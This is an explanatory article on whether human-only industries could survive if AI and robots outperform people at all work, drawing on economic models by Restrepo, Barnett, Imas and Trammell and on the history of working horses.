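# Can human-only industries survive once AI outperforms people economically?

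## What a human-only industry is, and what it needs in order to last

A human-only industry, also called a human-specific industry, is one in which people do the work although machines could do it better or more cheaply. In professional chess, for example, computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, but audiences and sponsors still pay for people to play. Such industries employ few people today, and they haven't needed to employ more because there is plenty of other work that machines do badly or not at all. If AI and robots came to outperform people at everything, human-only industries would be the only employers left, and anyone who works for a living would have a stake in whether they can last.

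### What it means for AI to outperform people

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give one of the most precise definitions of AI outperforming people economically. They asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would let them do it. "Every task" includes physical work, such as wiring a house, lifting a patient or folding laundry, as well as office work.

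The wording matters a great deal. In that survey, from fall 2023, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of reaching this point by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years makes little sense. They could not explain it, but one of their guesses is that people who picture whole occupations think of physical handling, or of employers adopting the machines, and forget the instruction. The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but it is still easy to assume that if a machine could do a job, it will be doing it.

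Whether a machine works "more cheaply" than a person depends on the person's wage. If a cleaner charges $20 for a job and a machine does it for $15, the machine is cheaper until the cleaner offers $14. A person is always cheaper at some wage, so anyone making the claim has to specify the wage. The demanding version of the claim uses the subsistence wage, which just covers a person's food, shelter and other upkeep. If upkeep costs $60 a day and a machine does the day's work for $40, nobody can underbid the machine and still live on what the job pays.

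A robot's speed is a poor guide to its cost. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for much of that. Costs can also change quickly. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which an AI model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The AI processing cost an average of $164 per attempt with the original control software and about $13 with a modified version, using the same AI model. Both costs are far too high for the job, but such a large drop from a software change is a good reason not to rely on this year's figure.

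Outperforming a worker is also different from helping one. A call-center agent who uses AI to translate and draft replies can handle more calls. The employer may then cut staff, or may sell more of the service because it is cheaper to provide. Fortune (2026) cites research on eBay, where an early AI translation feature raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI may now be making labor easier to trade across borders. As long as part of the job needs a person, more demand can mean more jobs. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) reports figures from Cresta, which sells AI to businesses, suggesting that customer support still needs people. AI alone resolves 9% of conversations, and people and AI together handle 76%. Once AI can handle the whole conversation at lower cost, employers will meet extra demand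 with more AI rather than more workers.

By December 2026 AI did not yet outperform people across the economy as a whole, though it was much closer to doing so in office work than in physical work. In September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 69% on a test of business workflows. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, the model met every criterion in 31% of attempts. On November 25 the firm released a test in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks, as Laurente-Ticong reported, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Controlling a body was difficult, as well as planning. In another November test, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 work routines with free-floating grippers and none when it had to work through a simulated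 robot's body, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026). Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that call centers worldwide had 5.3% fewer workers than at their peak in December 2023. But US unemployment was 4% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The labor force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, which helped keep the rate down, but most people in it still had jobs.

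### Why work might stay with people anyway

Even if machines outperform people, a person might still clean offices, because the machines can do more valuable work. Say a robot, with the computing capacity it needs, can spend an hour cleaning four offices or doing laboratory work worth $400. A person can spend the hour cleaning one office or doing laboratory work worth $4. Each office the robot cleans costs $100 in lost laboratory work, while each office the person cleans costs $4. So the person should clean, although the robot is four times as fast. Economists say a producer has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up less than others by doing it, even if others do it better.

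The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that the person has something useful to do, not that the job pays enough to live on. The cleaner is protected because robots are scarce. If factories keep building them until an extra robot costs only $8 an hour to own and run, a robot can clean an office for $2, and a person who cleans one office an hour can earn at most $2 an hour. Scarcity could last longer for physical work than for desk work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and handling objects often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. It shows that people could keep essential physical work for a long time if compute stays scarce relative to what the robots need.

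Concerts, by contrast, survive because people want someone to play for them, even though a recording is cheaper and often sounds better than the concert does from the back row. A concert is a human-intrinsic good, a good or service that buyers value partly because a person made or provided it. It is unclear how many goods belong in this class, and some of the evidence is discouraging. In an experimental market for games, *Creative destruction* (2026) found that a human-made label did not raise what buyers would pay, and neither did telling them that the money would go to the human producer. But players never meet a game's designer, so the result may not apply to work where the buyer and the worker meet in person.

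Juries stay human because the law requires it. Software might weigh evidence better than jurors do, and some defendants might prefer it, but courts would still seat human jurors. This is reserved work, meaning work that law or binding agreement keeps for people. Jury service is a duty that pays only a token fee, but a legislature could reserve paid occupations in the same way, as Bill Gates proposes under the name "Human Reserved" in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*.

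Different kinds of human work would end for different reasons. Cheap robots would eliminate cleaners' jobs but not concerts or juries. Concerts would lose their audiences if tastes changed. A legislature could quickly abolish juries, regardless of what robots cost or what people prefer.

Many real jobs mix these reasons, and a doctor's mixes all of them. When a patient has a suspicious lump, software may read the scan better than any radiologist, but the law may still require a licensed physician to order the surgery. The patient may want a person to break the news and may pay extra for that, though probably not if it means a worse choice of treatment. A human may also keep examining lumps by hand for a while, because good robot hands are scarce and earn more elsewhere. If the licensing law were repealed, a smaller profession might survive on bedside manner. If patients' tastes changed but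 the law didn't, it would keep doctors in jobs even though few patients wanted to see them. Gates told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI in health care, and that a profession might have protection while its members use AI to raise their output. It is hard to say how much of the job would then still depend on the doctor's judgment.

### The conditions for lasting

To support people over the long run, human-only industries need to pay a living wage and have buyers who both want what they sell and have the money to buy it. They also need binding rules, the power to enforce those rules, and territory for people to live on.

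The wage must at least cover basic living costs, and most people would want much more. A musician who earns $30 a day where food and rent cost $60 can't live on music alone and needs someone else to cover the other $30.

Willing buyers are harder to count than surveys suggest, because the people who prefer a human often don't control the budget. In a HubSpot and SurveyMonkey survey cited by ETV Bharat, 82% of consumers preferred human customer support, but companies choose which kind to pay for, and they are keeping their chatbots.

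The buyers also need money, and who has it depends largely on the labor share, the fraction of total income paid as wages. If a village earns $100 and $60 of it is wages, its labor share is 60%. Suppose income grows to $1,000, almost all the growth comes from machines, and wages rise to $90. The villagers earn 50% more than before, but their share has dropped to 9%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes a similar result from the economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, in which total wages end up no lower than before AI while the labor share tends to zero. Wages can therefore be decent even when the labor share is low, but most spending power then belongs to whoever owns the machines. Human-specific industries depend more and more on what these owners buy, or on what the state takes from the owners and passes on.

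The US labor share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI can't explain most of the decline, which has lasted several decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, among other causes, and lists AI only as a possible recent one.

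Rules matter most for work that the law reserves for humans. Human cleaners and concerts need only ordinary property and contract law, but human juries would disappear without the rule that requires them. A rule works only if it governs what people actually do. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, and one doctor signs two thousand machine-written diagnoses a day without reading them, the rule preserves that doctor's job but very little human medical work.

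Rules that favor a group of workers also create a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulated group gets rules made or kept for its own benefit. For example, a licensing board of practicing dentists might decide that only dentists may whiten teeth, which raises prices without making patients' teeth any safer. Capture, which economists normally treat as a defect, can both help and hurt a human-only industry. Workers who have captured their regulator will defend the rules that reserve work for humans long after the public has lost interest, but they may also give the public a reason to want those rules gone. Firms that own machines can capture regulators too, probably with larger budgets.

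Somebody must therefore have the power and the will to keep the rules in force. Workers and citizens have usually got their way through leverage, the ability to make others worse off by withholding labor, taxes, votes or military service, or by using force. City officials negotiate with striking train drivers because the strike disrupts the city, but the same strike would disrupt nothing if the trains could drive themselves. People without leverage might still keep their position if those who hold power are content with the arrangement. That would take a settlement, meaning a division of work, income and territory that no party able to overturn it wants to overturn. The division would be between people and the machine economy, the part of the economy in which AI and robots produce without human labor.

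A human-only industry needs territory, which is easy to overlook because people have always had some. Workers need somewhere to live and grow food, and the machine economy also needs land and energy for data centers, factories and power plants. If it can outbid people for them, rent and food prices rise, and so does the subsistence wage. A nurse who earns $100 a day lives comfortably when living costs are $60 a day, but can't cover them if they rise to $110, even if nothing about nursing has changed.

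A strong condition can make up for a weak one. If voters still control the state, for example, it can tax the machine economy and give buyers the money they lack. But the failure of one condition can also undermine the others. Suppose a country reserves nursing for people and pays nurses properly. Office workers then lose their jobs to AI and can't pay their hospital bills, so the state covers the bills by taxing the owners of the machine economy. Those owners now fund the nurses' wages, though they could staff the same wards with robots for less. They lobby for an exemption from the human-only rule. Patients still prefer human nurses, but they no longer pay for them. The nurses threaten to strike, but this gives them no leverage because robots could replace them the next day. Once the exemption passes, a hospital that wants to save money will pay a nurse no more than a robot costs to run.

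## What human work would earn if machines could do all of it

Some prominent economists expect people to keep working even if machines outperform them at everything, because people would still have a comparative advantage in something. In 2015, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued that comparative advantage would probably leave most workers with useful tasks, as *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts. Maxwell Tabarrok applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work people do, in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025). After a reader's objection, Tabarrok appears to have conceded that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. It also doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

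Comparative advantage can't determine pay because it depends only on ratios of productivity. If a robot costs $8 an hour and cleans four offices in that time, a person who cleans one office an hour can earn at most $2 an hour. If the robot became a thousand times faster at both cleaning and laboratory work for the same hourly cost, the ratios would be the same and the person should still clean, but an hour's work would earn a fifth of a cent. Cleaning and laboratory work would also be a thousand times cheaper, so the cleaner could buy as much of them as before, but food and rent might not be any cheaper.

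### Restrepo's model

Wages also depend on how much machine capacity there is and what else it could produce. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, builds a model around these quantities. He assumes that AI eventually learns to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. This includes physical work, for which "compute" means a bundle of computing and energy that runs the machinery. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, so the model excludes buyers who insist on a person at any price.

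For each kind of work, the amount done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labor. If it takes 5 units of compute to match an hour of carpentry, then 10 hours of human labor and 20 units of compute produce 10 + 20/5 = 14 hours' worth of carpentry. Because the two terms are added, machines can fully replace people within a task. But α can differ between tasks, so machines don't have to be equally good at everything.

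Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples. People would still value this work, but a shortage of it wouldn't hold back the rest of the economy.

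AI ends up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintain the power grid and machines do everything else. Compute grows every year, so the output of everything else grows, but the number of grid workers doesn't. Electricity becomes scarcer relative to other things, and the value of an extra hour of grid maintenance keeps rising. Eventually that hour is worth more than what the compute needed to replace it produces elsewhere, so the owners move some of that compute to the grid. With supplementary work this may never happen, because the value of an extra hour stops rising.

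This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both people and machines to specialize. In the original example by David Ricardo, the economist behind the principle, only one of the two trading countries has to. A very large country that trades with a tiny one may make both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices. Machines play the role of the large country in Restrepo's model, so their costs set the prices.

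Once AI can do all the bottleneck work and there is enough compute to run it, a worker is simply worth the compute that the worker saves. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $6 of output an hour wherever its owners put it. A carpenter who saves 5 units adds $30 an hour, and competition between employers makes that the wage. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where A is what a unit of compute produces ($6 here), Q is now all the compute in the economy, and H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers. Before AGI, compute and labor multiply each other's value, so more machines make each worker more productive. Afterwards they only add up. An extra carpenter contributes $30 an hour whether the economy has a million units of compute or a trillion.

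Supplementary workers earn less than the compute that could replace them would produce. Suppose replacing a waiter takes 8 units of compute, and diners value an extra hour of table service at $25. Those 8 units could produce $48 elsewhere, so nobody uses them to wait tables. If waiters' pay rose above $48, restaurants would switch to machines. Waiters may therefore keep their work indefinitely, but only because it is worth less than what the compute could produce elsewhere. A human-only industry that survives for this reason gives its workers little reason to expect a share of economic growth.

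### A vanishing share and a decent wage

Restrepo's model also limits the labor share to at most H/(Q + H), where H is the total computing capacity of human brains and Q is that of computers. Restrepo puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, the world's computers at about 10²¹. With 8 billion people, H is between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. The table shows the limit when Q is 10²¹ and when it is a billion times higher.

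| Operations per second per brain | Highest possible labor share with total compute of 10²¹ | Highest possible labor share with total compute of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 99.999% | 0.008% |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.99999% | 0.8% |

With compute at 10²¹, the limit on the labor share has no practical effect, because human brains together still have far more computing power than computers. Compute would have to double about 30 times to reach 10³⁰. The limit would fall to 50% after 16 doublings on the low estimate of a brain's computing power, or 23 on the high one. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the labor share effectively zero.

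*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the computing power of all human brains combined, when it is Restrepo's upper figure for one brain. With that mistake, the limit on the labor share would already be 0.1%. Brain estimates are also only a stand-in for how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job. If an AI needs a thousandth of what a brain uses, the labor share shrinks much sooner.

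Wages can rise while labor's share of income falls toward zero, as in the village where machines produced most of the growth. If ten carpenters together do work that would otherwise take 50 units of compute, they get half of all income when the economy has another 50 units, and about 1% when it has another 5,000. Each carpenter earns $30 an hour in both cases, which is a raise if they earned $20 before AGI.

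Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce at least as much as they used to earn. If their wages in the AI economy were lower than that, moving would raise total output. In a competitive market no such gain would remain, so wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

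This holds for workers as a group, but some of them could lose a lot. If a shortage of compute slows automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, wages rise and fall abruptly. For example, if only people can repair the grid, electricians might earn $200 an hour. Once software can do an hour's work with $30 of compute, their pay drops to $30 an hour as soon as employers adopt it. Lichtenberg sees an early sign of such temporary premiums in data-center construction, where workers earn about 32% more than on other building sites.

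### If AI keeps getting more efficient

Restrepo assumes that α, the compute needed to replace a person, eventually settles above zero. Without this assumption, it might seem that wages would fall to zero, since a worker who saves almost no compute should earn almost nothing.

In Restrepo's equations, the carpenter's wage doesn't fall if the compute needed for every task falls at the same rate. Suppose every task needs half as much compute. The carpenter now saves 2.5 units instead of 5, but each unit produces $12 of output instead of $6, so the carpenter still earns $30. The labor share does fall, because the existing stock of compute now does twice as much work.

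The main danger to wages is uneven progress. If the compute needed for carpentry halves while other work needs as much as before, the carpenter's pay drops to a little over $15, unless the carpenter can switch to work that still takes machines a lot of compute. The wages most likely to hold up are therefore those for tasks whose compute needs are falling more slowly than average. Physical work could keep its value for as long as it takes a lot of compute, but workers can't count on that, because an improvement in robot control could reduce the compute needed for many physical jobs at once.

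### If land and energy are fixed

Restrepo's argument about total wages assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also takes land, the AI-free zone has to compete for it with data centers and automated factories, and its workers may no longer be able to produce what they used to. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land. But people who own no land could still be worse off, because they would have to pay the rent.

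Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article that Epoch AI published, builds a pessimistic case on this kind of scarcity. Matthew Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. With land included, output is

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where T is technology, L is labor (human and artificial), K is physical capital such as factories and railroads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land together doubles output. The wage is what one more worker adds.

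For illustration, suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labor (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for land (c). If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while everything else stays the same, the wage falls to 16% of its old level, because a hundred times as many workers share the same factories and land. This could happen if AI copies multiply faster than people can build factories and railroads. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage recovers only to 63%, because the amount of land is fixed.

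Limited land lowers wages slowly in this example. Even if labor and capital both grow a millionfold, the wage falls only to 25% of its starting level, and a fourfold improvement in technology would offset that. The exponent of 0.1 is plausible, since natural resources earn a fairly small share of today's income. But if labor and machines can't easily replace land, land's share of income would grow as it became scarcer, and wages would fall faster than this formula implies.

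Barnett thinks technology could well keep wages up for many years, and even raise them, but is pessimistic about wages once technology can't improve much further. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow at some point. This argument is convincing about the very long run, but it doesn't tell us much about this century.

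Before the Industrial Revolution, wages stayed near subsistence because whenever they fell lower, people starved, workers became scarcer and wages rose again. AGI would remove this lower limit. AI workers need hardware and energy but no food, so if running one costs less than keeping a person alive, their numbers can keep growing after wages have fallen too low for people to live on. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are personal judgments rather than results of the model, and they already allow for the possibility that regulations or buyers who prefer people keep human wages up.

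In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even as their wages collapse, because they would live on investments, rents and government payments. The three run a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this being true. If they are right, a human-only industry might not need to pay a living wage. A potter who receives $200 a day from investments could be happy earning $5 a day from selling bowls.

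### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose wage fell below the cost of keeping them alive. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses in 1966 and expected the same to happen to people. The comparison fell out of favor because mass unemployment didn't arrive, but optimists about horses were also right for a long time.

For a long time, new technology made more work for horses. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet canals didn't leave England with fewer horses, because cheaper transport led people to ship much more. Railways replaced many long-distance coaches, and the number running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English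 transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*.

After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number of working horses in England fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on this decline: "There was always a wage at which all these horses could have remained employed." That wage would not have paid for their feed.

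The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and had fallen below 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). The decline took decades partly because early tractors were huge and could do only some of the work. They could plow, for example, but not weed between growing crops. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. A visitor to a farm that year could easily have concluded that the division of work between tractors and horses was stable.

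Comparative advantage couldn't keep horses employed, and *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example of why. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plow should have the horse plow one of them, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's upkeep costs for the day, the farmer is still better off without the horse.

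Feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced the demand for feed, but horses also needed stables, veterinary care and a lot of attention. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year caring for draft animals than around 1920. That time was valuable, and cheaper hay did not reduce how much of it a horse needed. For people, the equivalent would be an economy in which AI makes most things cheap but housing stays expensive. People could be worse off than horses in one respect. The land that had fed horses was freed for other uses as they disappeared, whereas a growing machine economy could make farmland scarcer.

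Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons to think people would fare better than horses did once engines arrived. Engines outperformed horses by roughly the same factor at everything, while AI may be a thousand times better than people at one task and only twice as good at another, which would leave people something to specialize in. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the AI and can spend the proceeds on one another's services. History offers some support, since wages rose over the past two centuries even though every worker faced competition from a growing number of other people, who are much closer substitutes than AI is.

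The point about specialization is weaker than it looks, because wages stop growing in Restrepo's model even when machines are much better at some tasks than at others. Tabarrok also accepts that people could produce more and earn less if AI makes what they produce so abundant that prices collapse.

More depends on whether new technology keeps making people more productive. In a toy model from the discussion under *Learning more from horse employment history*, investors can buy tools for human workers or fully automated equipment. If the human tools improve fast enough, people keep jobs that pay above subsistence indefinitely. If they improve by 1–2% a year while automated equipment improves by 10% or more, investors gradually stop buying tools for people, and wages fall because even a skilled carpenter can't earn much without a workshop. In Tabarrok's worst case, which is similar, robots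 about as intelligent as people replace many workers but do little for overall growth.

### Where newer models find work for people

Some newer models predict better outcomes for workers because they assume that AI never learns to do certain jobs. Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three groups. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders, see their wages fall. Those it can't replace, such as nurses and managers, see their wages rise in line with the economy. Workers who are also needed to build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, do even better. This may describe the next few years well. But if machines could do every job, everyone would be in the first group except people hired because they are human.

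*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines which firms would still hire people if AI overtook them at everything. All three authors work with Google DeepMind. In their main example, six coders, six writers and two coordinators can form firms with one another or with copies of an AI. The coders are bad at writing and the writers are bad at coding, so they do far better together than apart. The coordinators are bad at both, but they help a team stay productive as it grows. Running one AI copy costs 1, and people can earn 0.25 outside these firms.

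Without AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. Once an AI matches the average person, they all keep their jobs but earn only 2.90 and 1.30. Then the AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, without getting better at coordination. Coordinators now earn more than the specialists, 0.48 against 0.39, because they can raise the output of a whole team of very capable AI copies. (What the firms sell also becomes cheaper, so these figures overstate the loss for anyone who buys it.)

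This niche for coordinators lasts only while AI is bad at teamwork. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the size of an AI team currently raises its output by only about 40–60%, though the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Once the AI in the model is also better than people at coordination, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the coders and writers keep theirs in a market too small for a giant AI firm to benefit from its size. The paper applies this result only to AI that has just overtaken people, not to AI that keeps improving.

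The coders and writers also keep their jobs because they will work for very little. In another example from Imas and colleagues, people can earn 1 elsewhere, the same as the cost of an AI copy, instead of 0.25. All twelve specialists then lose their jobs at once when the AI's coordination passes a certain point, although it is still less than half as good as they are at their own specialties. The AI only has to be good enough at both tasks and at teamwork for all-AI firms to undercut human ones.

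If team size makes no difference to productivity, the model reduces to a simpler kind that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have used to study the path to AGI. In this simpler model, wages can rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive while people are still scarce in the tasks it can't do. As AI takes over more tasks, people crowd into the remaining ones, and wages can start falling well before machines can do everything.

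In this simpler case, people can keep some work only if, at the task where they compare best, their wage is a smaller share of a machine's cost than their output is of the machine's output. If a machine costs $10 a day and does twice as much as a person even at that task, nobody will hire the person for more than $5 a day. When living costs are $60 a day, only someone with another source of income can afford to take the job.

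## Whether buyers would go on preferring a person

A couple who want somebody to play the piano at their wedding will still want that if a recording is free and sounds better. If enough buyers felt this way about enough things, people could earn more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job, but Restrepo's model excludes such buyers by assumption.

### Why richer people might want more human work

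The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects these buyers to become more common as machines improve. If machines cut a family's monthly spending on food, furniture and software from $3,000 to $1,000, the family would have $2,000 a month for something else. Imas thinks a growing share of that money would go to the "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, hospitality and crafts, because customers there are partly paying for the person. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. People can eat only so much, so the money and the workers went elsewhere.

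Spending can move between sectors because relative prices change or because people want different things as they get richer. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates how much each contributed to changes in employment in 39 countries after the Second World War. Rising incomes accounted for over 73% of the shift that its model predicts within countries. Imas's figure of over 75% comes from an earlier version of the paper. In the paper's US data, a household that spends 10% more overall spends about 12% more on services but only about 4% more on farm products. The pattern was much the same above and below the median income, so the appetite for services doesn't seem to fade as people get richer, at least over the current range of incomes.

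The percentage is open to dispute. Comin and colleagues note that the economist Timo Boppart, using a different model and US data, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. A bigger problem for Imas is that the main estimates divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and trucking as well as massage. Many people who moved into service jobs were hired because machines couldn't do the work, and the data don't show whether customers would have kept paying them once machines could.

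The same problem affects Imas's evidence from household budgets. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But a rich family that hired a tutor in 2022 may simply have wanted the best tutor available, and the best tutors were human. Handmade clothes are better evidence, because the rich buy them even though good machine-made clothes are easy to get.

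Starbucks is another case where the machine alternative already exists. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its stores with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake. According to Imas, it is now hiring more baristas per store, and its chief executive credits "small details and hospitality" for keeping customers happy. This is encouraging, but it's one company's explanation of its own change of strategy. Baristas also wipe tables and clean up spills, so Starbucks may be hiring some of them for work the machines couldn't do.

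Imas also has to explain why people wouldn't get tired of human services, as they do of food. Imas proposes that people want what others want and can't have, and that this desire is hard to satisfy. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea on 118 people from a university pool, who could buy a T-shirt made specially for the lab. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to choose one to three people who couldn't buy it. The rest offered a median of $5, compared with $2.50 when everybody could buy. In auctions with another 274 people, random exclusion also raised bids. Excluding the people who wanted the shirt least had a much weaker effect, which suggests that bidders enjoyed having something that others had wanted.

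This finding would apply equally to a limited run of machine-made shirts. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the link to human work in a further experiment, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas's explanation is that buyers feel an AI could always make another.

Makers of AI art have an incentive to find better ways to prove that a work is unique, so the gap may shrink. It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond collectibles. An hour of a nurse's time is exclusive, since the nurse can't spend it with someone else, but exclusivity is rarely why patients want a nurse.

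### How a mild preference could take over the economy

Philip Trammell, an economist who doubts that human work will keep a large share of income, has nevertheless constructed a more striking case for it than Imas has. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines people whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L is the amount of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. Nobody needs human work to live well, and nobody ever wants it very badly.

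But human work stays scarce, because there is at most one worker per person. Suppose L stays at 1 while machines multiply. The price of each good reflects what a little more of it would add, which is e⁻ᴸ for human work and 10e⁻ᴷ for machine goods. The price of human work therefore stays at about 0.37. With two units of machine goods, each costs 1.35, so human work gets 0.37 out of a total of 3.07, or 12% of spending. With five units, each costs 0.067, and the human share is 52%. With ten, machine goods are still very useful, but all of them together cost less than 0.005, so the human share is 99%.

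The result depends on people getting tired of everything machines make. Trammell's counterexample is a philanthropist who could use machines to create happy artificial minds, and who would value the billionth such mind as much as the first. Less exotic possibilities include extra years of life and research into new products. Suppose each unit of machine capacity spent this way always adds 0.1. After about 4.6 units, ordinary machine goods add less than that, so all further capacity goes to the new use and the price of machine capacity never falls below 0.1. The labor share then peaks at about 44% and declines.

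| Machine goods per person (K) | Labor share if people tire of all machine goods | Labor share if one use of machines always adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 52% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 4% |

Trammell points out that a single person who has this insatiable taste and keeps accumulating machines could in principle drive the labor share to zero.

### Why the share might fall anyway

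The original example also assumes that only human work stays scarce. Natural beaches, historical artifacts, minerals and uncrowded flight paths would stay scarce too, and richer people would also bid up their prices. Human performance isn't obviously a larger part of the economy to begin with than these other scarce goods. Forethought puts the arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector at less than 0.6%, while mining alone is 1.2%.

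In contests, people care about having more than their rivals. If two companies in a lawsuit each use ten AI lawyers and one switches to twenty, the other has to do the same, and neither ends up with a better chance of winning. People may keep spending on contests long after they have all the furniture they want. Trammell shows that if only the relative amount matters, doubling the supply of AI lawyers halves their price at most, so total spending on them doesn't shrink. If the biggest spender nearly always wins, as might happen in a war, contests can take up a growing share of income. Lawsuits could take up a shrinking share, because at some point both sides have all the legal help they can use and the evidence decides the case.

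Time is limited as well, however rich people get. Trammell changes the satisfaction formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-provided goods and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. A day with human goods is worth 1, and a day with machine goods is worth N(1 − e⁻ᴷ). If N is 2 and K is 1, the machine day is worth 1.26, and it's best to spend no time on human goods at all, even free ones. Most people wouldn't go back to riding horses if somebody offered them free rides, either.

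The formula is too extreme because it treats every hour the same, while people want variety. Even a very good film gets tedious if it lasts all day. The argument also suits entertainment much better than care. A patient recovering in a hospital bed has plenty of time, and may be glad if someone comes to talk.

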